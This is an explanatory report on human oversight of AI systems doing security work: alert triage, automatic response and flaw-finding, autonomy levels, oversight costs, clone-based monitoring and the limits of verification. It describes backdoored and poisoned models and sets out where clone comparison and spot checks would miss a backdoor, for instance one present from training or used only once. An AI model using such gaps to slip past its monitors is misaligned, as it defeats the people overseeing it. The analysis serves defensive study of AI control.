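# Human oversight of AI systems that carry out security tasks, and what it costs in time and computation

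## Security work done by AI, and the ways people can supervise it

Large organisations usually have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to those it finds. AI systems now do some of that team's work, and some of the work of engineers who look for flaws in software before attackers find them. A delegated security task is any security work that an AI system does on behalf of a person or organisation. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people check, stop, correct or undo what the system does. Oversight takes staff time and computing power and delays the work, so an organisation has to decide for each task which actions people will check, when, and how closely.

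### Three delegated tasks

Alert triage is the sorting of security warnings. Computers keep logs of who signed in, which programs started and what left the network. Detection software checks those logs against rules that describe suspicious patterns, and raises an alert for every match. A junior analyst then searches the logs around the alert, and either closes it as harmless or escalates it to more experienced colleagues. Most alerts are harmless. Many of these are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Analysts can only recognise them by checking the local context, which takes time. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) measured the alerts at one security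 operations centre. It received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, according to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026); 0.01 per cent came from true attacks, 27 per cent from failed attempts, and 49 per cent from activity with a business reason.

Microsoft offers an agent (here, a language model that can use tools and work through several steps) that does this sorting inside its security product, Defender. When a relevant alert appears, the agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. If it judges the alert to be a false positive, it labels it as one and closes it. If it judges the alert to be malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. In both cases it attaches a written explanation, and analysts can change the classification. Analysts therefore see the alerts judged malicious as part of their normal work, but see the closed alerts only if they look for them.

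Automatic response begins when software detects what looks like a real attack. Microsoft says its Defender software combines signals from devices, accounts and email into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and acts on them. Isolating a computer blocks most of its network traffic but keeps its connection to the security services, so staff can still investigate it. Disabling an account stops an intruder from using a stolen login. Microsoft advises acting against both the device and the user, because doing only one leaves gaps.

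Practitioners disagree about how much a mistake matters here. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) quotes one who thinks acting late is the bigger danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day, and another who considers automated actions too risky. They may have different accounts in mind, since an office worker can perhaps wait until morning, but an account that a payment system runs under has to be unlocked sooner.

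The third task is finding and patching software flaws. A system reads the source code, or feeds a program malformed inputs until something breaks (fuzzing). It triggers the fault again to confirm it is real, writes a patch to remove it, and tests whether the program still works. The patch then has to go into the live product. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the results of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, whose rules forbade human help during the final. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted and produced acceptable patches for 68 per cent of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

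Outside competitions, people tend to be involved again. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) examines XBOW, an automated flaw-finder that topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where testers report flaws for rewards. A separate program first checked each of XBOW's findings, for instance by opening a web page in a browser to see whether an attacker's script ran there. The company's security staff then reviewed the reports before submitting them, although the company advertised XBOW as needing no human input.

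### Why the output needs checking

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given output. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ullah and colleagues in which eight language models judged whether code contained flaws. The models' answers varied between runs, and their judgements were "unfaithful", meaning that the stated reasons did not reliably show what had produced the verdict. Similarly, an analyst who reads the explanation attached to a closed alert cannot be sure whether it describes the actual basis of the decision or is only a plausible story.

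Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving as expected when an accident or an attacker disturbs its inputs or its model. In the same experiment, renaming parts of the code changed GPT-4's answer in roughly one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four, although neither edit changed anything relevant to the flaw. Attackers can exploit the effect of renaming because they choose the names in their own code. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and these rates may not hold for its successors.

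Some vocabulary for errors is needed as well. A false positive is a harmless item that the system judges malicious; a false negative is a malicious item that it judges harmless. Recall is the share of malicious items that the system flags. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a staged attack, and even the best of the five missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, a recall of just under 60 per cent. (Nearly all of those 225 came from two kinds of website scanning, so the figure may not carry over to other attacks.)

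Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious. Microsoft claims a "confidence" of 99 per cent or more for Defender's automatic containment and defines this as the precision of its detectors. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't measure recall, the share of attacks that the detectors catch. Software that acts only on the most obvious cases can have high precision and low recall. Whether a missed attack or a false alarm is worse depends on the task. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate incidents, weights missed attacks more heavily, on the grounds that a miss lets the intruder stay while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. That seems right for triage, but it is less clear for automatic response, where a false alarm takes a working computer offline.

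The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious. When it is very low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, because harmless items so greatly outnumber malicious ones. People often don't expect this. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which presents a detector for malicious commands, reports far more false positives than its developers had expected. They traced the excess to the base rate only afterwards.

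Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. Research by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Ghanem, found that it affects experts as well as novices and is hard to reduce through training, so assigning a qualified reviewer does not by itself prevent it.

### When the person comes in

Under approval before action, the system prepares certain kinds of action but waits for a person's consent before taking them. A rejected action never has to be undone, but the attack may continue during the wait. Microsoft implements this as a list of pending actions that staff approve or reject one by one. Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody responds. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a pending action expired after seven days and counted as rejected, so a team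 too busy to open the list in effect rejected everything on it. Organisations can also require approval only for drastic steps. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a scheme in which log searches run automatically once a second AI component has checked the reasoning behind them, but an analyst must click a button to approve disconnecting a computer.

With live supervision, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The person intervenes after the first actions have taken effect. For example, if a system that is blocking internet addresses during an attack starts to block paying customers, the supervisor can halt it and lift the blocks, but some customers will already have seen an error page. Live supervision needs a display that people can follow, a stop control that works quickly, and a supervisor who is paying attention.

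In an audit after the fact, people examine all completed actions or a sample of them. Microsoft keeps a history in which staff can reverse a device isolation, restore a quarantined file or restart a stopped service. Reversing an action does not undo its consequences, though. Staff can quickly reopen a wrongly closed alert, but by then the intruder will have had days to act.

### Matching the form to the action

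An organisation can use different forms of supervision for different tasks. Ghanem proposes a scale of five autonomy levels and assigns a maximum level to each kind of action.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | May supply information | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act themselves |
| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares the action and executes it after consent | Approve each action, having formed a view before seeing the recommendation |
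| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts alone within limits that people set beforehand | Watch, veto or halt, and audit a sample afterwards |
| L4, full autonomy | Acts alone | Learn of it afterwards, or not at all |

L2 requires approval before action. It is stricter than a plain approve button because the reviewer must reach a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. L3 combines live supervision with an audit. L4 includes at most an audit.

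The scheme has three human roles. The operator performs or approves individual actions, and needs to be competent at the task and have enough time for each decision. The supervisor sets and adjusts the limits within which the system may act alone, monitors it, and can halt it. The accountable owner decides which kinds of action may reach L3 or L4, accepts the remaining risk, and answers for the outcome at every level, including the one where no one is watching. Ghanem wants this owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

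Five properties of an action determine the highest level at which it may run: how much harm a mistake would do, whether and how fast people can undo it, how long the decision can wait, whether the result can be checked independently, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. Reversibility matters most. A reversible action with limited effects can run at L3 inside what Ghanem calls an envelope, a class of permitted actions with limits that an accountable person has set in advance. Blocking a suspicious address qualifies if the block expires automatically. Isolating a production server can run at L3 only if the organisation has tested automatic restoration; otherwise it needs approval each time, at L2. Generated code that touches login or encryption also needs approval each time, at L2. People always make some decisions themselves, including whether to widen an envelope, retrain a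 detection model or switch off a security control.

Alert triage does not fit neatly into this scheme. Ghanem puts enriching, de-duplicating and ranking alerts at L4 because none of these changes the organisation's systems, and he also names alert triage as a whole as ready for higher autonomy. Closing an alert does not change those systems either, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a wrong closure lets an attack proceed unseen. Attackers also produce some of the evidence used to judge an alert, and there is often no independent way to confirm that the alert was harmless. Read strictly, Ghanem's criteria would therefore keep a system that closes alerts at L1, where it gives advice. He leaves each organisation to set the thresholds that might settle the question, and his article is conceptual and reports no new experiment.

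Ghanem's scheme is also one of several. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) likewise has five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, but ties them to thresholds of trust in the system, meaning an attitude towards it rather than actual reliance on it. Mayoral-Vilches has six levels, adapted from those for driving automation, and ranks systems by what they can do unaided, whereas Ghanem asks what an organisation should permit for a given action. Mayoral-Vilches also counts a human as "in the loop" even if they only review the work later, while Ghanem keeps that phrase for approval of each action. A buyer therefore learns rather little from a claim that a product has a human in the loop unless the vendor also says when the human comes in and what they can still change.

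### What oversight uses up

Reviewers' time is the most obvious constraint. According to Microsoft figures given in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*, 90 per cent of emails reported as phishing are harmless, and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish that one is. Microsoft was announcing a product that does this work, so 30 minutes is probably not typical. When analysts run out of time, alerts go unread. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines a measure for this, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which teams ignored 67 per cent of the 4,484 alerts they received each day.

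Some security actions can wait longer for human review than others. A patch for a minor flaw can wait until the next day, but if a computer is sending customer records to an intruder, the attackers may finish before a reviewer has read the request for approval. When there is too little time for a competent review, Ghanem's scheme rules out approval of each action, and the organisation has to choose between L3 and not automating at all.

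Microsoft's customers also need to have computing capacity set aside before the triage agent will run, and checking the agent by machine takes more. An automated monitor is a rule, a classifier or a second model that checks another system's actions and blocks or reports some of them. When the monitor is a large model, every check uses more computation. One of the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested investigates the same alert several times independently and takes the majority verdict, which multiplies the work by the number of investigations.

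A hypothetical security operations centre with deliberately round numbers helps show how these limits interact. It receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. A person needs five minutes to review one alert. An AI system takes 20 steps per alert, where a step is one call to the model or one search of the logs. This centre has fewer alerts than the one Yang and colleagues measured, and a larger proportion of them are real attacks, so it is a fairly easy case.

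## The argument for controlling security AI instead of trusting it

Ghanem asks how much control each kind of action needs. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) argue in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* that an organisation is never justified in handing security work to an AI system without supervising it. Taddeo and Floridi worked on the ethics of technology at the University of Oxford, and McCutcheon worked at a British defence laboratory. Their article is a short philosophical argument followed by practical requirements, and it reports no experiment of its own.

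### Trust and reliance

Taddeo and colleagues use "trust" to mean delegating a task to a system with little or no control over how it does the task. Relying on a system means delegating the task but keeping some control, above all the power to stop it. Both terms describe how much control people keep, so a security team that seriously doubts its triage agent still trusts it in this sense if nobody ever opens the alerts it closes. Microsoft's agent lets analysts change its classifications, but that option gives them little control if they never use it.

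On this account, trust can be justified, provided the person delegating has properly assessed how trustworthy the other party is. They must predict from past behaviour how likely the other party is to do the job as expected, and weigh the harm if it fails to. Taddeo and colleagues consider the risk too high if that probability is too low or cannot be estimated.

Advocates of control argue that nobody can estimate how trustworthy a security AI is. A good record does not show how the system will handle a new kind of attack, since attackers look for inputs the system has never processed. A good record also does not show that the system is intact. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden association that changes the output only when a particular trigger appears, and the system's record can be flawless until then. In one experiment they cite, researchers added pictures of stop signs with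 a special sticker to a model's training data and labelled them as speed limit signs. The trained model then classified any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign.

Even then the change may be too small for anyone to notice. Taddeo and colleagues imagine a system that controls entry to a building and lets in an intruder wearing specially made glasses, without raising an alert. Because the system is opaque, staff who do see a wrong output may be unable to tell whether an attack caused it. They can't settle the question by testing every possible input, because there are far too many.

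Taddeo and colleagues argue that organisations should keep delegating security work to AI systems, because the systems do some of it well, but should keep them under control. That control has to suit systems that learn, are opaque and face changing attacks. It also has to be "feasible in terms of resources", especially time and computation.

This kind of argument can show that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence offered for it. If a system with a dormant backdoor would also have a clean record, then a clean record of any length cannot rule out a backdoor, and a security team can know this without an experiment. But the argument cannot establish how often attackers plant backdoors in security products, how much harm a given control prevents, or whether the control is worth the resources it uses. The examples come mostly from drug dosing, road signs and image recognition, and they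 show only that such attacks are possible.

Being unable to estimate the probability of failure also does not by itself show that the risk is too high, because risk depends on the stakes as well. A manager could reasonably let a system that only drafts a weekly summary of closed incidents run unsupervised, even without knowing how likely it is to go wrong. The argument is much stronger for a system that closes alerts, blocks traffic or changes code.

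### Calibrated trust and certification

The main alternative is to trust a system by degrees, according to the evidence. Under the trust thresholds of Mohsin and colleagues, a system may do more on its own as people come to trust it more. An outside body could also supply the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), a report from a Brussels think tank, draws on work by Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It suggests that third parties could audit AI systems for resilience to unusual and malicious inputs, and that such audits might develop into certificates. A buyer who cannot inspect a model would then have some reason to trust one product more than another.

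Taddeo and colleagues would reply that a certificate is itself a record of past behaviour. It describes how the system performed in the auditor's tests and doesn't cover later tampering or attacks the auditor did not think of. They want certifiers to require adversarial training and continuous monitoring, and they object to standards meant to make users trust a system and therefore leave it unmonitored.

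Some of this dispute is about the meaning of "trust". Most people would say that they trust a colleague whose work they also check, while Taddeo and colleagues would call that reliance. Pupillo and colleagues recommend both standards that support reliability instead of trustworthiness and certification that includes assessments throughout a product's life. There is still a practical disagreement about whether to reduce control as a system builds a good record.

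A good track record probably should increase trust in an agent when its errors are accidental. An agent that has correctly closed ten thousand alerts caused by the backup software will very likely be right about the next one, provided that alert has the same kind of cause. But an intruder who knows which alerts nobody reviews has a strong reason to make an attack look like the backup software. The case for calibrated trust is therefore poor where an adversary can choose the inputs, which is the situation Taddeo and colleagues have in mind.

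### In-house development, adversarial training and the clone

Taddeo and colleagues turn their demand for control into three requirements, which fall mainly on the companies that supply security AI.

In-house development means that the supplier designs and trains the model itself, and collects, checks and securely stores the training data. They argue that rented services give attackers a way in. For example, a breach at a cloud company can expose both the model and its data. They accept that in-house development would prevent many attacks but not all. A security product built on another company's language model does not meet the requirement. One example is the experimental flaw-finder built at IBM and described in *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), whose main configuration depends on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini.

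In adversarial training, one AI system attacks another during development, so that the developers find weaknesses and the defending system learns from the attacks. The value of this training depends on how sophisticated the attacking system is, and Taddeo and colleagues want standards to set a suitable level of sophistication.

Parallel and dynamic monitoring runs 24 hours a day after deployment. The supplier keeps a clone of the system in a controlled environment and regularly tests it with simulated attacks. The clone's behaviour serves as the baseline, and staff receive an alert when the deployed system departs from it by more than a set amount, called the divergence threshold. Suppliers would choose the threshold case by case, according to the risk. At 0 per cent, any difference raises an alert. Taddeo and colleagues warn that this may make monitoring unworkable, but they expect differences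 to be rare in a system that meets the other two requirements, so 0 per cent might be practical there.

The article does not specify whether the clone also receives the deployed copy's live inputs. If it receives only simulated attacks, staff can compare general tendencies, such as the share of alerts each copy closes, but they have no baseline for an alert that an intruder has just set off. To compare individual decisions, the supplier has to replay the live inputs on the clone. A triage agent also searches logs, so the supplier must record the search results and feed them to the clone. Otherwise the two copies may differ only because the logs changed between their searches.

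### What a comparison with the clone reveals

The clone is most useful when an attacker or an accident later changes the deployed copy. The clone still behaves as the original did, so their outputs differ as soon as the change has an effect. A 0 per cent threshold makes sense here because it catches even the slight deviations that worry Taddeo and colleagues. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a roughly similar fault at Anthropic. An error in the software that ran the company's models kept them from choosing the most likely next words, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. The error went undetected for weeks. Routine comparison with a sound copy would probably have exposed it sooner.

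A backdoor that an attacker adds after deployment is harder to catch. The deployed copy and the clone behave the same until the trigger appears, so staff can detect the backdoor during the attack at the earliest, and only if the clone receives the triggering input too. If the deployed copy keeps learning from live data, ordinary learning also makes it drift away from a frozen clone, and a 0 per cent threshold flags all of that drift. The supplier could keep the two together by training the clone on the same data, but the clone would then also learn any false examples an attacker had planted there.

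If the flaw was already there when the supplier made the clone, both copies have it. They may well make the same mistake on the same input, and then even a 0 per cent threshold produces no alert. This limitation can affect the example that Taddeo and colleagues use to illustrate the need for their requirements, a threat detector whose hidden backdoor lets a chosen attack through. If the backdoor dates from training, the clone is little help. Either in-house development has to keep the backdoor out, or the simulated attacks have to include its trigger, which the attacker presumably chose to be hard to guess.

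Ordinary weaknesses are a problem for the same reason. If renaming parts of a program misleads GPT-4, it will tend to mislead a clone of GPT-4 too. Comparing a system with its clone detects changes in the system, so it can miss errors that were there from the start. Using the clone as a benchmark is also in some tension with the argument's premises, because staff then rely on the clone's behaviour in past exercises, and Taddeo and colleagues deny that past behaviour shows a system to be sound.

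### When two sound copies disagree

Two copies of a language model can respond differently to the same input even when neither has a fault. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero. There were 80 distinct versions among the 1,000 responses. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

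This happens because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it gets 0, whereas subtracting the enormous number from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

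When a model checks code for security flaws, its verdicts on the same code can change from run to run. Wu and colleagues scanned one version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, ten times with the same model and rules. In each run the model judged the same 8,115 places in the code where a flaw was possible. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, but many of them differed between runs. The ten runs together reported 243 different locations, and only 56 of these appeared in every run. Nearly all the variation came from the model changing its verdict, not from crashes or lost reports. Five of the places contained flaws that Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four.

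That study covers one library and one main configuration, but other papers report similar results. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that none of the language models it tested gave consistent results over three identical rounds. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) cites a report that a scanner for malicious AI agent add-ons changed its verdict on 14 per cent of them over five runs at temperature zero.

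A 0 per cent threshold would therefore raise alerts continually, even when nothing was wrong. Any two of the Pillow scans shared about 79 per cent of their findings. If one were the deployed copy and the other the clone, roughly 28 of the 134 findings in an average run would have no match in the other scan. Taddeo and colleagues expected in-house development and adversarial training to make such differences rare, but neither affects batch sizes or rounding. They were writing in 2019 about machine learning in general, and their expectation may hold for simpler classifiers.

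In the Pillow scans, 93.1 per cent of the places received the same verdict all ten times, and most of the rest were borderline. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured the numerical variation directly, found that it has little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Staff could use a disagreement between two copies as a sign that a case is borderline, but not as a sign of tampering.

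One remedy is to rewrite the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one, though the code was not fully optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. This method makes a 0 per cent threshold workable again, as long as both copies use the same hardware and software. A firm that rents its model over the internet usually cannot control this. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), says that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

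Suppliers could instead tolerate small differences, but someone would have to decide how small. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested this with a language model that answered general-knowledge questions, scoring how far apart two answers were in meaning. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched pairs, but this was an easy test because the mismatched pairs were answers to different questions. When Alimoğlu substituted invented answers to the same question, the threshold accepted 27 of 29. Running the model more often did not help, because it made the distance estimate more precise without changing the threshold. A threshold calculated separately for each answer caught 19 of the 29. The experiment was small and the work of a single researcher, but the problem seems general, because an attacker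 who changes only the important detail can stay within the normal range of variation.

For a finer comparison, Karvonen and colleagues feed the finished text to a trusted copy of the model and work out which token it would have chosen at each position, given the preceding text and the same random numbers. An early difference therefore doesn't spread through the rest of the answer. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched between sound runs, but a 300-token answer could still contain several mismatches, so a 0 per cent threshold would fail here too. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how much sound runs normally differ and flag anything beyond that range. From 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly identify a model whose numbers had only 4-bit precision, a common way to save money. Subtler faults took thousands of tokens to detect, and with one of the three models their standard score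 missed the slightest faults when the sound runs came from different types of hardware. The method also assumes that the trusted copy is sound, so it is no better than the clone at finding a flaw that both copies share.

### What a second copy costs

Replaying every input on an equal clone roughly doubles the computation, not counting the simulated attacks or the review of differences. The hypothetical centre, with its 10,000 alerts a day, would go from 200,000 steps to 400,000. If both copies also ran the slower, repeatable calculations at the speed Thinking Machines Lab measured, they would together use a little over three times the computing time of one ordinary copy. Differences between the copies also take up people's time. Suppose two sound copies disagreed about one alert in a hundred. At five minutes each, the 100 disagreements would occupy a reviewer for more than eight hours a day,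 in a centre that has 10 real attacks to find.

The method of Karvonen and colleagues takes less computing time than a full replay, because a model can often process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one. The saving is probably smaller for a triage agent, which reads long logs and writes short answers, because the trusted copy has to read the logs too.

Taddeo and colleagues concede that their requirements may be too expensive for average commercial products. They say small and medium-sized firms may adopt the requirements only in part, depending on the business and on what the system protects, while national security and defence should meet them in full. This is consistent with their definitions, which count partial control as control, and with their condition that control be feasible. But it leaves smaller firms without guidance on which requirements to keep.

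The system could be compared with its clone at intervals. The 2019 article insists on constant monitoring, but two years later, in the report by Pupillo and colleagues, Taddeo calls for parallel monitoring "or punctual checks" against the clone, which seems to allow occasional comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend spot checks, arguing that a systematic fault will show up in a random sample. If the hypothetical centre replayed one alert in a hundred, the clone would add 2,000 steps a day instead of 200,000, and a fault that affected many alerts would probably appear within a day or so. Spot checks would probably miss a backdoor that an intruder uses once, since the sample would have only a one in a hundred chance of including that alert.

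## Why testing before deployment cannot settle the matter

Suppliers would have much less need for clones and spot checks if they could find every flaw before releasing a system. Taddeo and colleagues argue for constant monitoring partly on the grounds that nobody can test every input. Computer scientists have worked out how large this obstacle is and how far mathematical proof or random sampling can overcome it. Both depend heavily on the size of the system and the kind of input it reads.

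### Testing every input

A malware detector might describe each program by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the file contains debugging information. Suppose an attacker can change 50 of these features without stopping the malware from working. Each changeable feature doubles the number of variants, so there are 2^50 of them, or about 1.1 million billion. At a million tests a second, the supplier would need about 36 years to try them all. A thousand computers would cut that to 13 days, but ten more changeable features would bring it back to about 36 years.

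Real detectors use more features than this. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, trained malware classifiers on data that describes each program with 2,381 features. Only five are yes-or-no, and most of the others can take many values, so the number of combinations is larger still. For a triage agent that reads text, even a command of 20 keyboard characters has about 3.6 × 10^39 possible forms.

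Testing a random sample of variants gives limited assurance. If the supplier tries a million variants at random and the detector catches every one, the supplier can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than three variants in a million get through. With 2^50 possible variants, that could still be more than three billion. An attacker needs only one of them and doesn't have to search at random.

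### Proving a property instead

Verification replaces individual tests with a proof. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for all of them. A program then tries to prove that the condition always holds or to find an input in the set that breaks it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for 45 experimental networks that warn unmanned aircraft of collisions. They proved, for example, that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

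The difficulty comes from how a network calculates. Each node in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds them up. In a very common type of network, the node then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. If an engineer knew which sums were positive, the network would reduce to linear equations, which standard software solves quickly. But the signs depend on the input, so each node has two cases, and a network with n nodes can have up to 2^n combinations. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 such nodes, so it can have up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

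Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is hard. A method that found them quickly for every ReLU network would also quickly solve many other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

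NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however. Any verification program will probably fail on some networks, but a particular small network may still be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the nodes and only occasionally had to split the problem into cases. Later programs are much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between such programs, which still includes the aircraft networks. Some of the original proofs about these networks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

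The same contest includes networks built to be hard to verify. Their designer turned logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into networks, each of which can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. This kind of conversion is roughly why verification is as hard as solving logic puzzles in general. Yet four programs settled all 100 of these networks too.

### How far verification reaches

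The contest's organisers run every program on rented computers of equal cost, and nominally allow six hours for each set of questions. The table gives some of the 2026 results. A question counts as settled if the program proved the property or found a counterexample. A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts, and a transformer is the type of network that language models are based on.

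| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Average time limit per question | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision warning | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes | 186 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 200 (next best: 123) |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100 seconds | 150 |
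| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 18 |

Factors other than size also matter. The large image classifier has far more parameters than the transformers, but some of its 18 questions allow only one pixel to change. The perfect score on the transformers also calls for some caution, because the organisers could not independently confirm the 77 proofs that the next-best program could not match, and the program that produced them made ten errors on other questions.

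The winning program settled 63.3 per cent of another, harder set of 60 questions, about image classifiers trained to be robust. The classifiers' developers had drawn these questions from a collection of 60,000 and deliberately included many difficult ones. On the full collection, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the same program ran out of time on only 5 per cent.

The malware result suggests that a supplier could verify some properties of a small, specialised detector today. That does not extend to the much larger language models that investigate alerts or write patches. Qwen3-235B, the open model in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, has 235 billion parameters. That is about 1,700 times as many as the largest network in the contest and about three million times as many as the transformers in the table.

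Verification programs also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant over two months, gave none.

### What a proof says about malware

A proof covers only a condition that someone can write down. For the aircraft networks this is fairly easy, because distance and speed are numbers and engineers agree on what counts as far away. Nobody can write down "every malicious program" in the same way. Researchers usually settle for a narrower property called local robustness, which means that if the network classifies a known example correctly, it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of that example.

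Robinette and colleagues asked what "a small distance" means for a program file. They took 100 files and let every feature vary by up to 0.1 per cent of its range. With their smallest model, they could prove that the verdict stayed the same for 19 of them. When they allowed changes only in counts and continuous measurements, such as the number of imported libraries or the average length of text strings, they could prove it for 96. Each check took about a second or less.

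Many of the changes the first test allowed are impossible in a real file, such as a 0.1 per cent increase in the feature that records whether the file has a debugging section. The figure of 19 is therefore a poor guide to real attacks. The figure of 96 is more meaningful, but it doesn't cover an attacker who adds a debugging section, which changes that feature completely. All three models were about 99 per cent accurate on ordinary test data, so those results revealed none of these problems.

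### Certification by random sampling

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a method that also works for networks too large to verify. It treats the network as a sealed box. The tester adds random noise to the input, runs the network, notes the answer, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The most likely answer under noise becomes the verdict. This procedure amounts to a new classifier, the "smoothed classifier", and its verdict provably stays the same within a certain distance of the input:

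R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- R is the certified radius. To measure the distance between two inputs, the tester squares the change in each number, adds up the squares and takes the square root.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise. About two-thirds of the random changes are smaller than σ.
- p_A is the probability that the network gives its most frequent answer on a noisy copy of the input, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. The tester can only estimate them, and so uses a cautious lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B.
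- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the network classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies as malicious and 10 per cent as harmless. Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If the split is 99 to 1, R rises to 1.16. If the split is even, R is 0 and the tester cannot certify anything.

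*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that the guarantee is probabilistic, since an unlucky sample could make the network look steadier than it is. Reducing that risk takes many runs. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about half. In the hypothetical security operations centre, 1,000 runs for every alert would raise the daily total from 200,000 steps to 200 million. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a supplier who wants to advertise it has to deploy that slower version.

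Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their classifier labelled 49 per cent of the pictures correctly with a certified radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had worked at that scale. Still, 0.5 is a small distance. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in a typical ImageNet picture, shifts each value by only about a third of one brightness level on a scale with 255 steps.

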